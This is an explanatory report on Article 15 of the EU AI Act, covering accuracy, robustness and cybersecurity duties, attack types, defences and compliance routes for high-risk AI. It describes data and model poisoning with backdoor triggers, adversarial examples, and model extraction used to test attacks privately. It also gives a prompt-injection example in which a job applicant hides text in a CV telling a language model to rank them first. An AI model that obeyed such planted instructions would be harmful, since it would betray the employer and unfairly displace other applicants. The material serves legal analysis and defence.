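# Cybersecurity and accuracy in high-risk AI: how attacks change outputs, which defences count, and what EU law requires

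## What EU law asks of high-risk AI, and how an attack makes a system wrong

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI and has been in force since August 2024. Its strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems, whose mistakes can injure people or deprive them of a job or a right. Article 15 requires these systems to be accurate, robust (able to cope with errors and faults) and secure against people who try to manipulate them.

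Suppose a hospital uses software to sort scans into "suspicious" and "clear". One day the software marks a scan with a tumour as clear because a failing part in the scanner has covered the image with noise. Another day the scanner works properly, but the software makes the same mistake because someone with access to the hospital's network has altered the image on its way from the scanner, too slightly for a radiologist to notice.

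Both patients get the same wrong answer, but the remedies differ. A new scanner part and a check that rejects noisy images will deal with the first failure. They do little about the second, because the altered image looks fine and passes the check. To deal with that failure, the hospital has to keep intruders away from its images, and the developer needs software that still gives the right answer after small deliberate changes to an image. Good results on noisy scans are poor evidence of how the software will handle altered ones, because scanner noise is random and only sometimes triggers a weakness in the software, whereas an attacker looks for a weakness and exploits it.

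### The model and the system around it

The software in the hospital is a system that contains a model. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, defines a model as the part that computes outputs, such as classifications or predictions, from input data. The system also includes the components around the model, such as the code that prepares each scan and the screen on which the radiologist reads the result.

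To train a model of this kind, the developer feeds it thousands of scans with known diagnoses, and a program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples. In use, the model takes a new scan (the input) and produces a label (the output), while its parameters normally stay fixed. An attacker can change the model itself by tampering with its training, or get a wrong answer from the unchanged model by tampering with a scan.

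Article 15 applies to the whole system. This gives developers some flexibility, because a check outside the model can sometimes catch the model's mistakes.

### Which systems are high-risk, and who is responsible

There are two routes to high-risk status, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out:

- The system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, and that product has to undergo a conformity assessment by a third party.
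- The system has one of the uses listed in Annex III.

Recruitment is one of the areas covered by Annex III. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) examines the Act's requirements for employers' systems built on large language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. The Act exempts some systems in Annex III areas from high-risk status because they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but the provider must document its assessment that a system is exempt.

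The hospital's software is an Annex I example. According to MedDeviceGuide's *EU AI Act high-risk classification guidelines*, an algorithm that analyses diagnostic scans and produces clinical interpretations is a medical device. It is high-risk if it is in Class IIa or above, because those devices need review by a notified body, an independent organisation that assesses products before sale. Simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, fall outside this category, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

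The European Union narrowed the definition of a safety component when it amended the Act in July 2026. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Being part of a regulated product is not enough, according to the recitals (explanatory passages) of the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Software that controls an infusion pump's dose is a safety component, but a program that helps staff navigate the pump's menus probably is not.

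Article 15 applies directly to products under the laws in Section A of Annex I. For products under Section B, which has included machinery since July 2026, the corresponding requirements are to come through each sector's own legislation. Medical devices are in Section A today, but Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* describes a pending Commission proposal to move them to Section B. *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, in the Pharmazeutische Zeitung, reports that the European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the wider medical device reform. The TÜV-Verband, the association of German technical inspection bodies, responded that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

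The provider must do most of the work under Article 15. The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether or not it charges for it. The deployer is the organisation or person using the system under its own authority in a professional capacity. Both definitions are in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act. In the example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that commissions its own classifier and runs it under its own name is both the provider and the deployer.

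### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The July 2026 amendments postponed the application of Article 15 to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems, but did not change its wording. The European Commission's *Article 15* page has the full text, which is five paragraphs long.

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design and develop a high-risk system so that it reaches an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and performs consistently throughout its lifecycle, so passing a test on the day of sale is not enough. The Act sets no numerical threshold. Recital 74 ties the level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art, so an error rate that is tolerable in one use may be unacceptable in another. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds this openness coherent with a law that covers all kinds of AI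 system, but concludes that detailed standards must complement it.

**Paragraph 2** requires the Commission to work with bodies such as metrology authorities, which are responsible for reliable measurement, to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. It mentions accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", but does not name cybersecurity.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to state the system's levels of accuracy, and the metrics behind them, in the instructions for use. The most familiar metric is clean accuracy, the share of correct outputs on inputs nobody has manipulated. If software that checks scans for tumours sorts 940 of 1,000 unaltered scans correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. But if only 10 of those scans show a tumour, software that marked every scan as clear would be 99% accurate and miss every tumour, so a hospital also needs to know what share of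 tumours the software finds. Neither figure measures how the software performs when someone alters the scans.

Paragraph 4, which also covers feedback loops, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, such as those caused by the noisy scanner. These may arise inside the system or in its surroundings, including from people and other systems that interact with it. Providers must take technical and organisational measures, for example redundancy, which can include backup and fail-safe plans. Software that cannot read a noisy scan might pass it to a radiologist instead of giving an unreliable result.

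The same paragraph covers systems that keep learning after release. Suppose the tumour software learns from radiologists' reports, and the radiologists have started to rely on the software. If the software tends to miss a type of tumour, the reports will start to omit it too, and training on those reports will reinforce the mistake. Providers must eliminate the risk of such feedback loops or reduce it as far as possible, and address any loops that remain.

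**Paragraph 5** covers attacks such as the altered scan. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Some authors also treat this resistance as a form of robustness. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for listed attacks and weaknesses specific to AI. A provider that plans only for prevention will be unprepared if an attack succeeds.

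Ordinary computer security still matters. Recital 76 covers both attacks on AI-specific assets, such as training data, and weaknesses in the surrounding IT infrastructure. The intruder in the hospital may have needed both a stolen password to reach the image and a weakness in the model that let a tiny change alter its output. Jugel states in *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation from the European AI Office, that a high-risk system that is not cybersecure is not safe under the Act. This does not require perfect security, and CEN-CENELEC state in their draft that no set of measures can remove every risk.

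### The attacks listed in Article 15(5), and prompt injection

The list in paragraph 5 has five items.

- Data poisoning is the manipulation of training data so that the resulting model behaves wrongly.
- Model poisoning is the manipulation of a pre-trained component that a provider then builds into a system. Like data poisoning, it can leave a backdoor: hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.
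- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that a model makes a mistake. Using one is also called model evasion.
- A confidentiality attack extracts training data, model parameters or hidden instructions from a system. One variant, membership inference, reveals whether a particular person's record was in the training data.
- Model flaws are weaknesses in the model itself that an attacker can exploit. The Act does not define the term. A plausible case is a classifier that has learned to go by a hospital's stamp in the corner of the image instead of by the tissue: anyone who discovers this can change the answer by changing the stamp.

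The Act and the draft CEN-CENELEC standard define some of these attacks differently. The draft standard limits "adversarial example" to small changes to an input, such as artificial noise patterns that mislead image recognition. The Act refers more broadly to inputs designed to cause a mistake, so large and obvious alterations also qualify. The draft standard has the broader definition of data poisoning, which includes data that a system looks up while in use, whereas the Act refers only to the training data set. A provider who copies definitions from one document into a risk assessment based on the other could therefore miss some attacks.

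Prompt injection, which is not on the list, means placing instructions in text or images that a language model reads, so that it follows them instead of its task. The attacker can type the instructions into the system (direct prompt injection) or hide them in material the system will read later, such as a web page or a document (indirect prompt injection). For example, a job applicant might add text to a CV, invisible to a human reader, that tells the model to rank the applicant first. Language models are vulnerable to this because they receive both the employer's instructions and the CV as text, and nothing reliably marks the CV as material to assess rather than instructions to follow.

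The omission probably makes little legal difference. The article introduces its list with "shall include", which does not suggest a complete list. A doctored CV is in any case an input designed to cause a mistake, and the applicant may submit a CV but has no authority to direct the ranking. CEN-CENELEC define both forms of prompt injection and cover threats to generative models in a separate clause.

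### Where an attacker can change an output

An attacker who wants a wrong output can intervene in three places. The table shows them for the tumour software.

| Place | What the attacker does | Who gets wrong answers | Who can guard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Slips wrongly labelled scans into an image collection that the provider uses | Potentially patients at every hospital with the software | The provider, before release |
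| Bought-in components | Publishes a ready-made image model with a backdoor, which the provider adapts for tumours | Any patient whose scan contains the trigger | The provider, and the supplier of the component |
| Live inputs | Alters a scan between the scanner and the software | The patient whose scan it is | The provider through the system's design, the hospital through its network |

In the first two cases, the damage happens before the hospital receives the product. An ordinary accuracy test can miss it, because a model with a backdoor may do well on every scan that lacks the trigger. Live inputs are different because the provider does not control the hospital's network and has to decide at the design stage how much protection to expect from it.

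The table omits model theft because copying a model doesn't change its output. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise reads Article 15 as concerned with how a system behaves under interference, not with theft or copying of the model. That reading fits the opening sentence of paragraph 5, but the list that follows includes confidentiality attacks, and CEN-CENELEC count model extraction (copying a model by using its answers) among them.

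Theft belongs on the list because it makes other attacks easier. An attacker without a copy of the model has to experiment on the live system, where repeated odd scans may attract attention and the provider can limit the number of attempts. With a copy, the attacker can test thousands of alterations in private and send the hospital only the scan that works. Even an imperfect copy helps, because an input that produces a wrong result in one model often does the same in a similar one. Leaked instructions also help someone planning a prompt injection, who can word the planted text to fit them.

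## Sorting a failure under accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity

When a high-risk system gives a wrong answer, the provider has to decide which duty in Article 15 the failure comes under. It can sort most cases by asking what happened to accuracy, whether someone caused the failure on purpose, who that person was, and whether they exploited a vulnerability. The answers affect how much protection the Act requires and which measures count towards it.

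### Four questions about a failure

The provider can start with accuracy. If the hospital's software misses a tumour on an ordinary scan, with the scanner working and nobody interfering, the software is not good enough at its task and the failure comes under accuracy. If it does well on ordinary scans but badly on noisy or altered ones, the failure comes under robustness or cybersecurity, depending on what caused the noise or alteration.

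A single accuracy figure can hide a disturbance. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 scans show a tumour. Software that finds nine of them and makes no other mistake is right 99.9% of the time. If an attacker alters the scans with tumours so that the software finds only one, accuracy falls only to 99.1%, but the share of tumours found falls from 90% to 10%. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, point out that a model can look more robust under one accuracy metric than under another. They suggest research on "robustness hacking", by analogy with choosing flattering measures of fairness.

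An attack can also leave accuracy unchanged. In its guide to the cybersecurity requirements, AESIA (2025), Spain's supervisory agency for AI, gives the example of a legitimate user who gets a system to reveal what earlier users asked it. The system may still do its task perfectly, but this is a cybersecurity failure because paragraph 5 lists confidentiality attacks.

If something did disturb the system, the provider needs to know whether the disturbance was deliberate. A CV may contain invisible text because the applicant planted an instruction for the model, or because white text from a template remained when the applicant converted the file. The provider can often tell from the wording, since leftover template text would not include an instruction to rank the applicant at the top.

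The person's identity matters because paragraph 5 concerns attempts by "unauthorised third parties". A stranger who breaks into the hospital's network is clearly one. A technician at the software company who tampers with the training data has authorised access and a contract, so is a third party only on a broad reading. AESIA adopts that reading in its guide, which extends the term to insiders who act outside their proper functions and counts legitimate users among the possible attackers. The guide is not binding, but it indicates how one national authority is likely to approach such a case.

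Paragraph 5 also requires that the person exploited a vulnerability, as an applicant does by hiding an instruction in a CV. Inventing a degree deceives the employer but exploits no weakness in the software, which reads the CV correctly.

Nolte and colleagues propose testing whether a vulnerability is specific to AI by replacing the AI model with fixed rules written by people and checking whether the vulnerability disappears. With rules that count keywords, a hidden instruction would have no effect, but hidden keywords copied from the job advertisement would still work. Only the first vulnerability is therefore specific to AI. Paragraph 5 covers both, but its list of measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and similar attacks applies only to AI-specific vulnerabilities.

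### Is security part of robustness?

These questions put accidents and attacks under different duties. Some writers on the Act don't separate them, partly because "robustness" had a wider meaning before the Act.

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by an expert group, treat security as part of robustness. One of their seven requirements is "technical robustness and safety", under which systems must be secure, accurate and reliable, and have a fallback plan. According to PANELFIT, a European research project on data protection, the group split this requirement into four components, the first of which is resilience to attack and security.

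Machine-learning researchers similarly call a model's resistance to manipulated inputs "adversarial robustness", and its ability to cope with noise or a new type of scanner "natural" or "non-adversarial" robustness. Engineers have a practical reason to group the two, because they can measure both by comparing accuracy on the original inputs with accuracy on changed ones.

This usage persists in work on the Act. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025), a framework for checking compliance, puts adversarial attacks under technical robustness and safety, alongside component failures and gradual changes in the data. *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs* (Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues, 2024) uses "robustness" to cover stable performance, safety and security, but its list of the Act's duties has separate entries for paragraphs 4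 and 5.

Nolte and colleagues argue that the law separates robustness from cybersecurity, with paragraph 4 covering unintentional causes and paragraph 5 deliberate ones. On this reading, what engineers call adversarial robustness legally falls under cybersecurity. They cite the history of the text as support. The 2019 guidelines did not mention cybersecurity, and a 2020 Commission white paper listed resilience to attacks under robustness and accuracy. The Commission's first draft of the Act, in 2021, was the first official document to distinguish the three terms, and it placed attacks under cybersecurity.

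Most of the recitals fit this reading. Under Recital 74, high-risk systems should have an appropriate level of all three qualities, with no distinction between them. Recital 75, on technical robustness, lists errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations but does not mention attackers. Recital 76, on cybersecurity, refers to "malicious third parties", data poisoning and adversarial attacks.

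Recital 27 supports the opposite reading, because its summary of the 2019 guidelines treats resilience against attempts to alter a system's use or performance as part of technical robustness. Nolte and colleagues consider this a remnant of drafting. They are probably right, although they note that the EU's Court of Justice gives recitals considerable weight.

*Regulating AI Agents*, a paper on AI systems that carry out tasks with little human supervision, seems to contradict them. In its discussion of misuse, it describes robustness under Article 15 as the ability to keep working as intended when "users or third parties" deliberately try to get around a system's safeguards. A footnote resolves much of the conflict by limiting the passage to adversarial robustness. The paper discusses accidental failures elsewhere, where it criticises the Act for a narrow idea of robustness that centres on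 technical faults, backups and fail-safes. The remaining difference is that the passage mentions users, whom paragraph 5 does not name.

Article 15 is better read as imposing separate duties of robustness and cybersecurity. If paragraph 4 already covered attacks, systems would have to be "as resilient as possible" against them, and the more flexible wording of paragraph 5 would be pointless. The Act also separates the two terms elsewhere. Suppliers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models must ensure adequate cybersecurity, but Nolte and colleagues found no matching duty of robustness. A company that builds recruitment software on such a model therefore cannot assume that the law required the supplier to make the model robust to typing errors or unusual layouts.

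The EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 weakens this separation because it defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include protection against accidents. Under Article 42(2) of the AI Act, a certificate issued under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of cybersecurity, as far as it covers the requirements of Article 15. Nolte and colleagues therefore see a conflict between the two laws' definitions.

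The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction in its AI Risk Management Framework. The framework's chapter *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) groups accuracy and robustness under "valid and reliable", and adversarial examples, data poisoning and the theft of models or data under "secure and resilient". The groups overlap because NIST defines robustness as maintaining performance "under a variety of circumstances", which could include an attack.

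A provider that sells in both the US and the EU should be careful with the word "resilient", because the US framework groups it with security, while Article 15 uses it in both its robustness and cybersecurity paragraphs. NIST is revising the framework, so the grouping may change.

### Why the label matters

The two paragraphs set different levels of protection. High-risk systems must be "as resilient as possible" against errors and faults, but only "resilient" against attacks, with technical solutions "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues conclude that the robustness duty is slightly stricter. They suggest this is because providers largely control the faults in their own systems but cannot foresee every attack, and attackers adapt to defences.

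*The Dangers of Computational Law and Cybersecurity* (2022) quotes a draft of the robustness paragraph that required systems to be "resilient", without the words "as possible". Those words may instead have been added as a concession to providers who feared an absolute duty. Either way, the gap between the two duties is probably small in practice, because providers have to meet both in light of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act's rules on risk management accept that some risk will remain.

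Paragraph 4 requires "technical and organisational measures", while paragraph 5 refers only to technical solutions. Organisational measures include staff training and rules on who may change a model. Nolte and colleagues find it unclear whether providers must take such measures against attacks, although other EU security laws require them and deployers must take them under Article 26 of the Act. A provider would be unwise to rely on the omission. AESIA recommends that providers list everyone who works on the system, define each person's permissions and train the staff in AI security.

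The label also affects measurement. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage ways of measuring robustness, but it does not name cybersecurity. If resistance to altered scans counts as cybersecurity rather than robustness, paragraph 2 covers it only as one of the "other relevant performance metrics".

This limits the problem, because accuracy under attack (the share of outputs that are correct when a specified attacker can manipulate inputs within specified limits) is a performance metric. Nolte and colleagues also expect the future benchmarks to cover cybersecurity. Providers need figures before those benchmarks exist, because Article 13 requires them to tell deployers what level of robustness and cybersecurity to expect. The compliance checklist in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* calls for a numerical threshold for robustness and, separately, indicators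 and thresholds for cybersecurity.

Finally, the label matters when a provider relies on compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Under Recital 77, some providers can show cybersecurity by meeting that act's requirements, but they still have to show accuracy and robustness separately.

### Which defences serve which duty

The table assigns the main defences to the duty they chiefly serve.

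| Defence | What it does | Main duty | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Trains the model on manipulated inputs paired with the correct answers | Cybersecurity, 15(5) | May lower clean accuracy, which comes under 15(1) and 15(3) |
| Redundancy and fallback | Switches to a backup or a person when something fails | Robustness, 15(4) | A second copy of the same model makes the same mistake on an altered scan |
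| Input checks | Reject or flag inputs that look wrong | Both | A check for noise misses an altered scan that looks normal |
| Access control | Limits who can reach the training data, the model and the live inputs | Cybersecurity, 15(5) | Does not stop people who may submit inputs, such as job applicants |
| Signed components | Use a digital signature to confirm that a file is the one the supplier released | Cybersecurity, 15(5) | Do not reveal a backdoor that was in the file before the supplier signed it |

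Several of these defences help with both duties. Checking a signature also reveals a file damaged by a faulty download, and access control can keep staff from overwriting a model by accident. Recital 75 gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when it leaves set boundaries. This works against both faults and attacks, provided the mechanism detects that the system has left those boundaries.

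Input checks need particular care in the documentation because the term covers quite different tools. A check that rejects noisy scans supports robustness. Bueno Momcilovic and colleagues describe a cybersecurity filter that blocks prompts containing characters that often make a language model produce harmful responses or leak its instructions. Engineers can refine the filter by testing how the model reacts to different characters, or they can retrain the model at greater cost.

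The same researchers link each defence to Article 15(5) through an assurance argument, which sets out step by step how the evidence shows that the provider has met the legal duty. Providers can use this method for any defence in the table by recording the failure it addresses, the paragraph of Article 15 it helps to meet and the test that supports it. This would expose the common mistake of offering results on noisy inputs as evidence of resistance to attack.

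A strong defence for one component does not make up for a gap in another. Paragraph 5 mentions training data, pre-trained components and inputs separately, and Nolte and colleagues infer that providers must assess each component on its own before combining the results. They add that the defences may interfere with one another, so the assessment of the whole system should cover that interference.

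### Hard cases

#### The applicant with hidden text

Paragraph 5 arguably applies because the employer invited the applicant to send a CV, not to decide its ranking. Recital 76 refers to "malicious" third parties, so a provider could object that someone who wants a job is not malicious. But the article itself does not contain that word, and other applicants lose their places whatever the motive. The Spanish guide also supports applying paragraph 5, because it includes legitimate users.

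A provider would gain little by winning this argument. Paragraph 4 covers inconsistencies that arise from a system's interaction with people, so the hidden text might fall under that paragraph instead, and its standard may be stricter.

#### The user who fools their own device

Suppose a patient uses a medical app that checks photographs of moles for signs of cancer, and edits a photograph so that the app recommends an urgent appointment. The patient is the app's intended user and is hard to describe as a third party, let alone an unauthorised one, so paragraph 5, read literally, does not apply. If paragraph 4 covers only accidents, it does not apply either, and the division proposed by Nolte and colleagues leaves this case uncovered. The description in *Regulating AI Agents* covers it by including users, but departs from the legal text.

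Article 9, on risk management, applies more clearly. It requires providers to evaluate the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, such as patients trying to see a doctor sooner.

The label makes little difference to the technical defence. A stranger could edit the photograph in the same way as the patient, so the model needs the same resistance to altered images in either case. Access control would not stop the patient, who is entitled to use the app.

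#### The feedback loop someone feeds on purpose

Article 15 covers feedback loops in its paragraph on robustness, whereas AESIA calls them a fundamental concept of AI cybersecurity. Both can be right, depending on the cause. The accidental loop through radiologists' reports is a robustness problem because nobody intends harm. It becomes a cybersecurity problem, data poisoning, if someone with access to the reports files false ones so that the software learns to overlook a type of tumour.

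An attack and a feedback loop can also combine. Once the software starts to miss that tumour, honest radiologists can repeat its mistake in their reports, which keeps the error in the training data after the attacker has gone. The provider therefore needs to control who can add reports and check whether the software's own mistakes are returning as training data.

The clause on feedback loops does not cover models that no longer learn. Nolte and colleagues note that feedback loops can affect these models too, because their outputs may change the people or situations they are later applied to. If a model's accuracy falls as a result, the provider may still have to act under paragraph 1.

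### Vague terms and the standards meant to fill them

Critics argue that the terms of Article 15 are too vague to apply. *Lost in Vagueness* argues that "robustness" has little practical meaning until a provider states what must stay stable and against which changes. A provider of recruitment software might specify that an applicant's rank should stay the same despite a different font, a typing error or a hidden instruction.

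Which changes matter depends on how the system is used. In the paper's example, attacks are a crucial concern for self-driving cars but not necessarily for an epidemiologist who forecasts the spread of a virus. Nolte and colleagues add that the Act does not define "lifecycle" or explain how to measure whether a system performs "consistently".

The reply is that EU product law deliberately sets essential requirements and leaves the details to technical standards, which experts can adapt to different products. The Commission's request for AI standards lists robustness and cybersecurity as separate items and allows for sector-specific specifications where appropriate.

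*Lost in Vagueness* accepts this division of labour but questions whether the planned standards will be detailed enough. When the paper appeared in November 2025, the EU had adopted only one international standard on robustness, a general overview of assessment methods for neural networks. A planned addition to the series also covered only neural networks. The paper proposes general standards for shared principles, further standards for particular fields, and a collection of tests that providers can help update. Nolte and colleagues also call for standards but warn that these may fall behind the technology.

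Standards can set a threshold for accuracy under attack, but they cannot settle the legal question of who counts as an unauthorised third party. The Commission can address that question in guidelines, though only the Court of Justice can give a final answer. Until the Court does, a provider unsure where a failure belongs is safer recording it under both paragraphs and meeting the stricter standard.

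## Choosing a way to show compliance

Once a provider knows which duties its system has to meet, it has to show that the system meets them. For cybersecurity, EU law offers three shortcuts:

- Follow a harmonised standard, a European standard that the Commission has requested and cited in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. This gives a presumption of conformity: authorities assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless someone shows otherwise.
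- Meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act.
- Obtain a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act.

Providers do not have to use any of these shortcuts. A provider can instead argue from its own tests and documents that its system satisfies Article 15, but it must then justify each choice itself. The first shortcut is the only one that covers accuracy and robustness, and the standards it depends on are not ready.

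### The deadlines

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the amending law of July 2026, fixes the dates from which Article 15 applies. For systems with a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, the date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

In the *Explanatory Memorandum* to its proposal, the European Commission wanted to tie the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support. The final law sets fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin then even if the standards are late.

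Sources disagree about when the EU adopted the amendment. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a page last updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. According to the regulation itself, the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, the Council took its decision on 29 June, and the text is dated 8 July. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) confirms.

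#### Systems already on the market

Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system that was on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. According to the recitals, this rule applies to a type and model as a whole, so a company that lawfully sells one copy of its recruitment software in November 2027 can still sell the same version in 2029 without meeting Article 15. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if they do not change.

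What counts as a significant change is less clear. Recital 177 of the AI Act equates it with a "substantial modification". Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. The definition does not fit old systems well, because they may never have had such an assessment.

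Retraining a model to resist a new attack might count as a significant change, though correcting a misspelt menu plainly would not. This gives providers an awkward incentive not to update old models. A company that expects to update its model regularly should not rely on the grace period.

#### Machinery

The Commission must add requirements corresponding to Article 15 to the EU's Machinery Regulation, which covers machinery such as a robot arm that uses AI to stop when a worker comes near. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those for the AI Act, so they have good reason to follow the drafts of those standards.

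### Route 1: harmonised standards

A published standard gives no presumption of conformity until it is cited in the Official Journal. The Commission first requests the standard. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC draft it, open the draft to public comment (the "enquiry"), normally hold a formal vote, and then publish it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the text and has it cited only if it reflects the law accurately.

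The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), requires every standard to include an Annex Z, which matches the standard's clauses to the provisions of the Act and identifies relevant requirements the standard does not cover. Providers should read this annex first, because a standard gives a presumption of conformity only for the requirements it covers. A standard cannot be treated as covering a requirement merely because it refers to another standard that does.

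The request also defines accuracy broadly, as the system's ability to perform the task it was designed for. The share of correct answers is only one possible metric.

CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the request expires on 28 February 2027. The table lists the most relevant standards ("pr" marks a draft or project).

| Duty | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, 15(5) | prEN 18282 | Draft, in public enquiry from May 2026 |
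| Accuracy, 15(3) | prEN 18229-4 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Robustness, 15(4) | prEN 18229-5 | Separate project since August 2026 |
| Quality management, Article 17 | EN 18286 | Published in July 2026, cited in October 2026 |

On 21 October 2026, European Parliament Research still listed every standard except the last as under development.

#### Cybersecurity

The draft standard on cybersecurity is the most advanced of the three for Article 15. It was submitted to public enquiry on 7 May 2026 (iTeh, *prEN 18282*), and DIN (2026), the German standards institute, took comments until 15 July. CEN-CENELEC describe its scope largely in the words of Article 15(5), from data poisoning to model flaws, and say it offers objective criteria for deciding on security measures.

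The draft also covers organisational solutions, so a provider that follows it will need more than the technical defences in paragraph 5. The Commission has asked the drafters to take account of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements, so following the standard should also help with the second route.

A faster procedure may allow the standard to be published sooner. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft with a positive enquiry can skip the formal vote, but comments from the enquiry are then not addressed until the next version. If prEN 18282 skips the vote, its first edition could contain faults experts already pointed out, and providers would soon have a second edition to follow.

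#### Accuracy and robustness

CEN and CENELEC originally planned a single standard for accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, listed under that title in an earlier data sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's quality and standards portal. They have since split it into Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists 4 August 2026 as the start date of the Part 4 project, and DIN gives the same date for Part 5.

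Part 2 of prEN 18229 is now about transparency, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026). DIN's entry for Part 2 still has the old title, but its abstract describes transparency. AESIA's older robustness guide cites prEN 18229-2 as an important reference, so someone who buys that draft today for guidance on robustness may get a document about transparency instead.

The accuracy standard will not be sector-specific, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. The standard may cover how the hospital's supplier should choose and report a metric, but it is unlikely to set the share of tumours the software must find.

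#### Quality management

EN 18286 is the only standard in the table that already gives a presumption of conformity. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication in July. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates the standard's legal effect to 14 October, after the Commission's decision appeared in the Official Journal. Reports that the standard came out in October probably refer to when it took legal effect.

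EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, such as how it assigns responsibilities and handles changes, which is the subject of Article 17, not Article 15. Compliance with the standard doesn't prove that a system resists attacks, because a company can have excellent procedures and still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in a CV.

#### If the standards stay late

The Commission can adopt "common specifications", technical rules that also give a presumption of conformity. In the meantime, providers can use the draft standards to organise their work. Following a draft gives no presumption of conformity, and the final clauses may differ. Much of the evidence should still be useful, because a test of how the software handles altered scans is relevant under any version.

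### Route 2: the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for "products with digital elements", broadly hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. Under new Article 42(3) of the AI Act, a high-risk AI system counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 if it falls within the scope of the Cyber Resilience Act and meets the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act.

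The shortcut already existed. The European Parliament and Council explain that they repeated it in the AI Act to make it more visible and did not intend to change how the two laws interact.

Article 12(1) sets three conditions, and a product must meet all of them:

1. **The product** meets the requirements in Part I of the Cyber Resilience Act's Annex I. Among other things, it must have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale, have secure default settings, keep out unauthorised users and protect the integrity of data.
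2. **The manufacturer's processes** meet the requirements in Part II, on handling vulnerabilities. The manufacturer must keep a list of software components, test the product regularly, fix weaknesses without delay and give outsiders a way to report them.
3. **The EU declaration of conformity** under the Cyber Resilience Act demonstrates that the product achieves the level of cybersecurity that Article 15 requires.

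#### Does ordinary product security cover attacks on AI?

The first two conditions may look too weak. Suppose a recruitment program encrypts its data, has no unpatched bugs and admits only authorised staff. An applicant submits a CV with hidden instructions through the normal upload page, and the model ranks that applicant first. Conventional security measures did not stop this because the applicant did not need to break in. If those measures were enough to satisfy Article 15, providers could ignore the attacks listed in paragraph 5.

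The third condition prevents this, because a declaration cannot demonstrate the level of protection in Article 15 if the manufacturer has not dealt with the attacks that matter for its system. Recital 77, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, supports this reading because it calls for the risk assessment under the Cyber Resilience Act to consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks and, where relevant, risks to fundamental rights. An assessment that covers only passwords and software updates is therefore incomplete.

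Part I may lead to the same result, because it requires a level of security appropriate to the risks. A manufacturer that has identified hidden instructions as a serious risk can hardly claim that a product with no protection against them is appropriately secure.

The objection does expose a practical weakness. A declaration of conformity is a formal statement signed by the manufacturer, and it is too short to demonstrate resistance to attack, so the evidence has to come from the technical documentation behind it. The recital in the amending law is also looser than Article 12(1), because it refers to requirements "covered by" the declaration. A manufacturer might conclude that one sentence claiming compliance is enough.

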